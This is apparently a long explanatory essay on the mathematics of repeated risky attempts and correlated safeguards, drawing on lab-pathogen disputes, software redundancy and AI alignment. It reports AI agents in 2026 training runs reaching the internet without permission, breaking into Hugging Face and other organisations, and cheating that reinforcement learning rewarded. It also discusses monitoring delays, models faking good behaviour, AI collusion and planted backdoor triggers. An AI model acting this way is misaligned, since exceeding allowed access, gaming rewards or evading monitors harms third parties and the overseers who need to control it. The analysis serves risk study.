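AI models can also learn from their own attempts during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards good results. If a model earns a reward by cheating, training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the July incident, and that training had reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to what the model did later. In September the agent did something that the reward already penalised. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision not to resume training that model.

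### Stopping after a failure

So far, one failure has led to another attempt. But a failure can also cause a halt, for instance if the police arrest the group or a company shuts down the system. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt leads to a permanent halt, and S the probability that an attempt succeeds before a halt comes. The first attempt succeeds with probability q. Otherwise, with probability (1 − q)(1 − d), it fails without causing a halt, and the situation is the same as at the start:

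S = q + (1 − q)(1 − d) × S

Solving for S gives

S = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, which allows them to go on for ever. S is therefore the highest the risk can get, and a limit on the number of attempts can only lower it. With q at one in a million:

| Chance that a failure causes a halt (d) | Attempts before a halt, on average | S, with unlimited attempts |
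|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Never | – | 100% |

The possibility that a failure ends the campaign is the best answer to the idea that enough attempts must eventually succeed. The IRA's line about having to be lucky only once depends on a failed bomb leaving the campaign free to continue. If even one failure in 10,000 ended it, a campaign with the reference case's one-in-a-million chance per attempt would fail 99% of the time. The chance of ever succeeding depends on the size of d, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, relative to q, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

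In practice, most failures are too ordinary to make anyone stop. In the reference case, 90% of attempts fail at the first barrier, as when a burglar tries a locked door and walks away. Suppose only near misses cause a halt. If every failure at the fourth, fifth or sixth barrier causes one, S is 0.1%, the chance of passing the last three barriers. If only failures at the last barrier do, S is 10%. If people ignore nine in ten of those failures, S is 53%. S still doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but it depends heavily on how early in the sequence a failure becomes alarming.

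The formula also assumes that the halt takes effect at once and stops everyone. If the halt is delayed, every attempt made in the meantime adds its own chance of success. If 100 organisations run separate series of attempts, each with a 1% chance of success before its own halt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, as in the reference case, with organisations in place of attempts.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

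None of the AI incidents of 2026 was an attempt at catastrophe, but they show how quickly companies notice that their barriers have failed and what they stop in response. The best documented incidents involve OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The July and August entries below come mainly from OpenAI's own accounts, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

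| Date in 2026 | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training first reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees signs of this in late May |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and then restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
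| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face |
| Late July to mid-August | OpenAI pauses risky research work, then resumes it case by case; reinforcement learning on its latest models for release stops for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest reinforcement-learning run, still holding back some smaller ones |
| 20 September | An agent in a different training run gets past the internet restrictions; OpenAI stops the run and then pauses its most capable models more widely |
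| 1 October | Training resumes |

The alert that exposed the unauthorised access came 54 days after that access began. If the million attempts of the reference case were spread evenly over a year, about 148,000 would fall within 54 days, and the chance of at least one success among them would be 14%. The internal team saw signs in late May, but they did not reach the people who handled the July incident in a form that showed their importance. OpenAI had good monitoring of its models' reasoning, but was not running it on those tests. The company estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

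Anthropic noticed its failures even later. It found three cases of its models breaking into real organisations only when it went back through 141,006 completed test runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. Halting in response could not have prevented anything that happened between the incidents and the review. In one of AISI's tests, agents also acted against real people and organisations. AISI has said it will introduce monitoring that can flag or block such actions while a test is running.

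In September, OpenAI noticed the problem far sooner. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human reviewer looked at it three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which led to confusion about whether to stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. At a million attempts a year, that delay allows 285 more attempts, which add about 0.03% to the risk. This is roughly three times the total risk the formula gives when d is 1%. When halts are frequent, the delay between alert and halt can therefore matter more than the chance of a success before the alert.

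OpenAI had already adopted a rule that would shorten this delay. For its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule raises d, because staff who are unsure halt the activity instead of discussing it. If the September alert was in the most serious category, the run went on about five times longer than the rule allows. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

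### What a restart does to the formula

The stopping formula treats a halt as permanent, but OpenAI ended both of its pauses. The first lasted two weeks for most of the affected training and several weeks for the largest run. The second lasted 11 days.

If work resumes with nothing changed, a halt only postpones the attempts. Each new stretch has the same chance S of a success before the next halt, so the chance of at least one success in n stretches is 1 − (1 − S)^n. At d = 0.01%, each stretch has a 1% chance, so 70 stretches give an even chance and 100 give 63%. A hundred stretches contain a million attempts on average, the same number as in the reference case. Unconditional restarts therefore bring back the basic formula, and a success again becomes almost certain with enough attempts.

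The outcome is different if each restart changes q. The table starts from a 1% chance in the first stretch and compares three cases:

| q after each restart | No restart | Three restarts | Six restarts | Unlimited restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Stays the same | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Doubles | 1.0% | 14% | 66% | 100% |

Small changes at all six barriers can halve or double q. Repairs made during a pause move q towards the top row, while a more capable model introduced after the pause moves it towards the bottom row. A company may also become less willing to halt, perhaps because earlier halts were expensive and nothing terrible followed. Only the ratio of q to d matters when both are small, so a company that becomes half as likely to stop after each restart faces the same risk as one whose q doubles.

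The evidence from 2026 does not settle which row describes OpenAI. It made real repairs in both pauses and considered the September incident less serious than July's, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the first incident proved insufficient. The models are also improving quickly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult to control. Some employees want to stop training new models altogether, and some fear that executives will put profits first. These accounts are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Any effect of these debates on the companies'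 willingness to halt would show up in d.

Companies have also delayed individual models. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. Holding back a release prevents attempts by the public, but not attempts by the model inside the company. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July incident.

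Companies could set conditions for restarting after a failed attempt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. If companies followed such a rule and could tell when they had met its condition, q would have to fall before attempts resumed, and the total risk would stay bounded, as in the top row. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed to such a rule, and one company's restraint would not stop attempts elsewhere.

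## Barriers that fail together

So far the calculation has multiplied the pass probabilities as if getting past one barrier gave no information about the next. In the guard and lock example, this made the calculated risk 2.5 times too low. With six barriers, the error can reach a factor of 100,000.

### The exact rule

Whatever the barriers are, the chance of passing all of them is

q = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × …

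The chance that an attempt passes all three barriers is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2). The vertical bar means "given", so P(3 | 1, 2) is the chance that an attempt passes the third barrier after passing the first two. This *chain rule* is always exact. A company that tests each safeguard separately measures P(1), P(2) and P(3) instead, and multiplying those is correct only if the barriers are independent.

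We can learn little about q by testing each barrier separately. If six barriers each let through 10% of all attempts, q could be anything from 0 to 10%. It is 10% if the same attempts pass every barrier, and 0 if no attempt that passes the first barrier can pass the second. For a million attempts, λ could therefore be anything from 0 to 100,000. The reference case has a λ of 1 only because it assumes the barriers fail independently.

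### One condition that defeats every barrier

A *common cause* is a single condition that defeats several barriers at once. An intruder with a stolen administrator password, for example, may be able to switch off the filter, the monitor and the alarm. Let c be the chance that an attempt meets such a condition. With probability c it passes everything, and otherwise it has to pass the k barriers in the ordinary way:

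q = c + (1 − c) × p^k

Suppose c is one in 100,000 in the reference case. Of a million attempts, on average ten succeed because of the common cause and one succeeds by passing six barriers. λ therefore rises from 1 to 11, and the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 99.998%.

Further barriers of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of barriers | λ if independent | λ with the common cause |
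|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 0.000001 | 10 |

The defender can do better by making the condition less likely. Halving c lowers λ from 11 to 6. Adding a seventh barrier that the password does not open, with the usual pass probability of 0.1, lowers λ from 11 to 1.1.

The formula assumes that each attempt meets the condition independently. If the condition held for every attempt or for none, the attempts would also tend to succeed or fail together, and the result would change again.

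### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually describe common causes with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. For redundant safety equipment, they typically use values between about 1% and 10%.

If two pumps are each out of action 1% of the time and fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time. With β at 10%, a common cause disables both 0.1% of the time, and separate failures coincide for another 0.008%. Both pumps are then out about 11 times as often as they would be with independent failures. A third pump would cut the independent figure by a factor of 100, but a common cause would still disable all three 0.1% of the time.

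In the reference case each barrier fails 10% of the time, so a c of one in 100,000 corresponds to a β of only 0.01%. At β = 1%, λ would be about 1,000. The usual values of β are for similar machines, often in the same building, and six quite different barriers should have less in common. But an analyst who puts c at one in 100,000 is assuming a β a hundred times lower than that of fairly well-separated pumps, and pumps don't face an adversary looking for a common cause of failure.

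The beta factor is also a simplification because it assumes that a common cause disables every barrier, whereas a real one might disable only three out of six.

### Attempts that differ in skill

Barriers can fail together even without a common cause, because some attempts are better than others. Suppose that 1% of the million attempts pass each barrier half the time and the other 99% pass each one 9.6% of the time, which keeps the average at 10%. The 10,000 better attempts then produce 156 successes on average and the other 990,000 produce fewer than one, so λ is 157.

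A defender who tested each barrier on all the attempts would measure 10% every time, as in the reference case. The difference appears only in the pass rates among attempts that actually reach each barrier:

| Barrier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Common cause, c = 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 18% | 55% |
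| 1% skilled attempts | 10% | 12% | 18% | 33% | 45% | 49% |

In both lower rows, the early barriers filter out ordinary attempts, so the last one mostly faces attempts it can't reliably stop. Rising pass rates along a sequence are therefore a warning sign that the barriers fail together, although they could also mean that the later barriers are weaker. With a common cause, this sign appears only after about a thousand attempts have reached the fourth barrier, which is too many to wait for if a successful attempt would be a catastrophe.

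A seventh barrier would halve λ here, to about 78. It would cut λ tenfold in the reference case and barely change it under a common cause.

The mean of p^k is at least as large as the kth power of the mean of p, and the two are equal only if every attempt has the same p. For two barriers, the excess is the variance of p across attempts. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) applied this to several programs written to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so the programs tend to fail on the same inputs even though they were written separately. Each input corresponds to an attempt, and each program's failure corresponds to passing a barrier.

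The inequality assumes that an attempt has the same chance of passing every barrier. If the barriers demand talents that rarely occur together, assuming independence overestimates the chance of passing them all. Suppose half of all burglars get past a guard 19% of the time and open a lock 1% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Each barrier lets through 10% on average, but only 0.19% of burglars pass both, compared with 1% under independence. A new barrier is therefore more useful if it is hard for the people who pass the existing ones.

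### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers once hoped that separate teams of programmers would make independent mistakes. If they did, a flight computer could run three versions of a program and take a majority vote, and the chance that two were wrong at once would be tiny. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

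Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 130 inputs on which two or more programs failed together. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

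The programmers were students who all solved the same problem, so the tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold in other settings. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming independence by default, because Knight and Leveson kept the programmers apart and the programs failed together anyway. AI models that check the actions of other AI systems also fail together. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges together missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. A fixed set of rules and one judge failed almost independently.

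### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

One instructive argument about multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards concerns how likely bird flu experiments were to start a pandemic by accident. Several laboratories, including Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for humans. In late 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments. Here an attempt is a year of laboratory work, and nobody involved intends harm.

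*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the chance of a pandemic by multiplying the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one infected worker sets off uncontrolled spread. US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four staff infections in biosafety level 3 facilities, the second-highest level, over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simulations and simple models put the chance of uncontrolled spread at between 5% and 60%. Together these give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. A second set of records, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, gives 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

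These products are correct, apart from rounding 0.12% down to 0.1%, but the death tolls are wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiply a world population of 7 billion by an infection rate of 24% to 38% and a death rate of 1% to 60%, and report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Those factors give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, because they later expect at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, which is roughly 0.01% of 17 million, while 0.01% of 2 million is 200.

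Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate below 1 in 70,000 per person-year and multiplied in one factor for each precaution. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed almost every line:

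| Step | Fouchier's factor | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected, per person-year | under 1/70,000 | The count includes people who rarely enter the laboratory, and work at all safety levels |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | × 0.1 | The size of the factor is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | × 0.35 | Many workers behind the historical rate had already been vaccinated, and the vaccine may not match an altered strain |
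| Antiviral drug after an exposure | × 0.2 | Prompt treatment is already in the historical rate too |
| An infected person starts wider spread | × 0.05 to 0.6 | None, as this is their own range |
| Vaccine and drug reduce the virus shed | × 0.01 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic than 100 |
| Quarantine | × 0.01 | Arbitrary, and useless if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus spreads less well in people | × 0.5 | The case for the experiments was that ferrets predict spread in people |

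Fouchier's multiplication is also correct. The first four lines give a probability of 1 in 10 million per person-year, or one infection every million years in a laboratory with ten staff. All eight lines give between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion per person-year, or less than one escape every 33 billion years in the same laboratory.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The starting rate accounts for a factor of 14, and the six precautions and adjustments account for the remaining factor of 2.9 million, including 10,000 from the two factors of 100.

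Fouchier's calculation treats all these steps as independent, although several rely on the same condition. The antiviral drug, the quarantine and most of the reduction in shedding work only if somebody notices the exposure in time. If somebody always does, the three factors multiply to 0.00002. If one exposure in a hundred goes unnoticed and the three measures then do nothing, their combined factor averages about 0.01, which is 500 times as large. This is the common-cause formula with c = 0.01, and adding more measures that depend on noticing the exposure cannot bring the combined factor below 0.01.

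Fouchier thinks an exposure in his laboratory is unlikely to go unnoticed because the laboratory monitors its equipment electronically and by eye. But Lipsitch and Inglesby point to a review of laboratory infections in which most had no identifiable cause, which suggests that people often don't notice exposures.

Their second example undermines the calculation more. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed three accidents, with anthrax, Ebola and influenza. In each, staff had taken dangerous material out of a high-security laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Workers who receive such a sample have no sealed cabinets, matching vaccine, drugs at hand or quarantine. One mistake therefore removes five of Fouchier's precautions, whose failure probabilities multiply to 0.0000007. If one in a million of the infections they are supposed to stop bypassed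 all five this way, the risk would more than double.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also assume some independence. Their 0.2% comes from work with many pathogens, mostly bacteria, while their 5% to 60% applies to influenza. Multiplying the two assumes that influenza workers become infected about as often as the average, and that an infected worker at Erasmus MC would be as likely to start an outbreak as one anywhere else. They concede that the extra precautions deserve some credit, but leave the amount to impartial assessors. Their starting rate is still better supported than Fouchier's. When no events have occurred in n years, the usual upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n, not 1/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years that gives 0.15%, close to their 0.2%.

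*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that US institutions recorded 11 laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010, none of which caused a death or spread to anyone else. These infections are poor evidence about a strain designed to spread through the air, because none of them involved a virus.

Klotz (2015) used the formula for at least one success to calculate the chance of a laboratory infection across 30 laboratories over ten years. The historical rate of 0.2% gives a 45% chance of at least one infection, while Fouchier's figure gives 0.03%.

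A later and much more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific fell between the two sides' estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports its result as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident with this kind of research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health funded 15 relevant laboratories, half of Klotz's 30. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would be 0.15% to 1.5% a year, and Fouchier's upper figure would be about one in 2 billion. The top of Gryphon's range is just below the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but even its bottom is tens of thousands of times Fouchier's upper figure, so Fouchier's estimate, which multiplied a string of factors, looks further off.

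Both sides of the dispute multiplied correctly, but they lacked conditional probabilities, such as how often an infection in a vaccinated worker goes unnoticed. Testing staff routinely, even when no one suspects an accident, is one way to weaken the condition that makes the barriers fail together. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* examines how much this would reduce the risk of an escape.

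### Seven ways to make AI safe

Developers of AI systems also rely on several imperfect safeguards, which they call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how this protection depends on whether failures are correlated, using an example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they do so 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even a beta factor of 1% would raise the joint failure rate to one in a thousand, ten million times the independent figure.

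To find out where between these extremes real techniques lie, Dung and Mai look at seven ways of *aligning* an AI system, meaning getting it to behave as people intend:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** does the same with ratings from another AI, based on written principles.
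- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Iterated amplification** builds up a model's abilities from tasks that a person has broken into easier pieces.
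- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

They then ask which of the seven would have a real chance of failing under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
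| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
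| Models carry the lessons of training over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three may be little safer than using one. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the last of the seven. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice on the most capable models.

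The entries also include two conditions that together would threaten all seven techniques. If models generalise dangerously, only Scientist AI still holds, and if developers won't pay for safety, nobody builds Scientist AI. Neither condition is far-fetched, and in fault-tree terms the two together come close to a cut set.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about how each technique works. The entries in their table record whether a technique might fail under a condition, but not how often, so q can't be calculated from them. Some entries are also doubtful because they conflict with the paper's text. In the text, Dung and Mai describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, and count extreme abilities as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table is more favourable on all three points.

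There is also some experimental evidence of joint failure. Dung and Mai cite a study in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks all failed to remove it.

They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose the current safeguards fail 10% of the time. Adding a technique that fails 5% of the time, always when the others also fail, lowers the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, lowers it to 3%.

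### Four layers against extinction

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the chain rule to the largest version of the question, whether AI will destroy humanity over the next few thousand years. By that they mean extinction, near-extinction or a lasting loss of people's ability to run their own lives. They name four things that could prevent it:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
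2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues define each probability on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed, so multiplying them is exact. There is in effect one attempt, which is the whole future, so q is the probability of the catastrophe. They work through five sets of guesses:

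| Outlook | Chance that each layer holds, in order | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment fan" for someone who puts most trust in the third layer and "cultural plateau fan" for someone who puts most trust in the second. All five products are correct, but a sixth example is wrong. For someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, they put the risk at 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or 32%. Their 24% is 0.75⁵, which counts five layers instead of four. They also write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact, the pessimist's chance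 of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, and the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the first two layers together an 80% chance of holding must give the last two together more than a 75% chance to put the risk below 5%. Whether that is too confident depends on the arguments about each layer, which reasonable people dispute.

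People can also easily supply the wrong probabilities. The formula needs each layer's chance of holding given that every earlier layer has failed, but most people asked how likely a layer is to hold will probably picture an ordinary future. Suppose a moderate optimist thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to keep safe, and that each layer has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, every layer has a 50% chance of holding. But each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the conditional chances of holding are 50%, 18%, 11% and 10%. The chance of destruction is 33%, about five times the 6.25% in the table.

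The failure of one layer could also strengthen the next. If scientific barriers do not stop AI from becoming powerful, its power may frighten governments into a ban they would never otherwise have considered. The chance that the second layer holds, given that the first has failed, could then be higher than an unconditional estimate.

One barrier's success can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no city is lost, nobody bans further development, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The technology's success in 2030 made a ban less likely, and a ban might have prevented the catastrophe in 2040. They suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses as arguments for a ban when they occur. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen,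 since preventing any single one may barely affect the chance of a ban.

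## Attempts that succeed or fail together

In the common-cause example, one attempt in 100,000 came with a stolen password, and P rose from 63% to 99.998%. Suppose the condition is instead a flaw in the alarm software, which has a one in 100,000 chance of being present for all million attempts and is otherwise present for none. The expected number of successes is 11 in both examples. But in the flaw example, ten of the 11 come from the rare case in which every attempt succeeds, so the chance of at least one success stays at 63%.

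Dependence between barriers usually raises λ, whereas dependence between attempts leaves it unchanged because each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Dependence between attempts instead makes successes cluster, so more periods have none.

### Successes in groups

Suppose the million attempts of the reference case come in groups of 1,000, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole. A thousand burglars might all use copies of one key, which either fits or doesn't. There are then only 1,000 independent chances, each one in a million, and P falls from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number of successes, λ, is still 1, because each group that succeeds adds 1,000 successes.

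Because λ averages over the periods with no success as well, the following always holds:

P = λ / (average number of successes when there is at least one)

| Size of each group | λ | P | Average number of successes, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent attempts) | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that raises P. If a million thieves each guess a six-digit code at random, the chance that at least one gets it right is 63%. If they coordinate so that each tries a different code, one of them is certain to succeed. If they all try the same code, the chance is one in a million.

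For a catastrophe that can happen only once, grouping attempts lowers the risk. For harms that can recur, the average loss stays the same, but the losses come all at once, which may be more than an insurer or a hospital can handle. Some harms are catastrophic only when many happen together, and then grouping raises the risk. Suppose an electricity grid can survive nine successful attacks in a year but not ten. If attempts are independent and λ = 1, the chance of ten or more successes is about one in 9 million, but if they succeed or fail in groups of 1,000, it is one in 1,000.

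### One unknown probability for every attempt

Attempts can also succeed or fail together because nobody knows whether a method works. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an attack is impossible and a 10% chance that it is possible, in which case each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The average q is one in a million and λ is 1, as in the reference case. But P is only 10%, and it is still 10% with ten million attempts, because every attempt fails if the attack is impossible.

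This case is easy to confuse with one in which the attempts differ from one another. Suppose the attack is certainly possible, but only one person in ten knows how to do it. Each person who knows how has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, and everyone else has none. The 100,000 informed attempts produce one success on average, and P is 63%. An analyst could describe either situation by saying q has a 10% chance of being one in 100,000.

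The two cases need different formulas. If each attempt draws its own q independently, an attempt whose q is unknown fails with probability 1 minus the mean of q. The failures are independent, so

P = 1 − (1 − mean of q)^N

and the spread of q makes no difference. If all attempts share one q, they are independent only once q is known. The averaging therefore has to come last:

P = 1 − mean of (1 − q)^N

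The second formula never gives a higher probability than the first, because high values of q add little to P once success is almost certain, while low values still reduce it. The two formulas nearly agree when there are few attempts. In the example of the attack that may be impossible, 10,000 attempts give a 0.95% chance of success, compared with 1.0% if the attempts were independent.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that uncertain pass probabilities call for a higher estimate of a small risk. In that example, P rose from 1.0% to 3.4% because the uncertainty raised the mean λ from 0.01 to 0.038. Independent attempts with λ = 0.038 would have a 3.7% chance of at least one success, so sharing the uncertainty across attempts lowered P slightly.

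The same distinction matters for the absence of visible civilisations, which puzzles people who expect the universe to be full of intelligent life. That expectation relies on formulas like the Drake equation, which multiplies a number of stars by a chain of fractions. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that using single values in such formulas implicitly treats highly uncertain fractions as known. When they used realistic ranges instead, they found a substantial chance that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life. Life may be very hard to start at every site, and adding more sites doesn't remove that possibility.

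### How slowly the chance can grow

An all-or-nothing q is a crude assumption. The *gamma distribution*, a family of curves for positive quantities, is more flexible. Its *shape* parameter, a, controls how spread out the values are. When a is small, most values are close to zero and a few are far above the mean.

Suppose that every attempt shares a q drawn from a gamma distribution with shape a and mean m. The height of the curve at q is proportional to

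q^(a−1) × e^(−(a/m)q)

For a given q, the chance that all N attempts fail is about e^(−Nq). Multiplying the two gives a curve of the same form, with a/m + N in place of a/m. The area under such a curve is proportional to that constant raised to the power −a. Dividing the new area by the old one gives the average chance of no success, which is (1 + Nm/a)^(−a). Since λ = Nm,

P = 1 − (1 + λ/a)^(−a)

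With a shape of 0.1 and a mean of one in a million, P grows very slowly:

| Attempts | λ | P if independent | P with a shared q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 60% |

Once λ is well above a, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the chance that every attempt fails by only about a fifth. Reaching a 95% probability of catastrophe takes about a billion billion attempts, compared with 3 million if the attempts are independent.

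Growth is slow because the true q is probably tiny. The median of this distribution is six in a billion, but a small chance of much larger values raises the mean to one in a million. Each failure also makes the larger values less likely. After a million failures, the mean of q falls to one in 11 million.

Epidemiologists use this formula for the number of people whom one infected person infects. Infectiousness varies between people but is the same for all of one person's contacts. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a shape of about 0.1 for the original COVID-19 virus, with about 10% of infected people causing 80% of new infections. If an infected person infects three others on average, the formula gives a 29% chance that a given infected person infects anybody. The chance would be 95% if everyone were equally infectious.

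The shape is hard to measure, though. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* estimates it at 0.70 from 9,120 confirmed cases in China, which raises the 29% to 69%. Estimates for one disease can differ sevenfold even with thousands of cases on record, so an analyst who picks a shape for a catastrophe that has never happened is mostly guessing. The 21% in the table illustrates how much the answer can change, and a different shape would give a different number.

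### Many tries at mathematics problems

Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can run a model on the same problem thousands of times. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The data came from an earlier experiment in which seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem.

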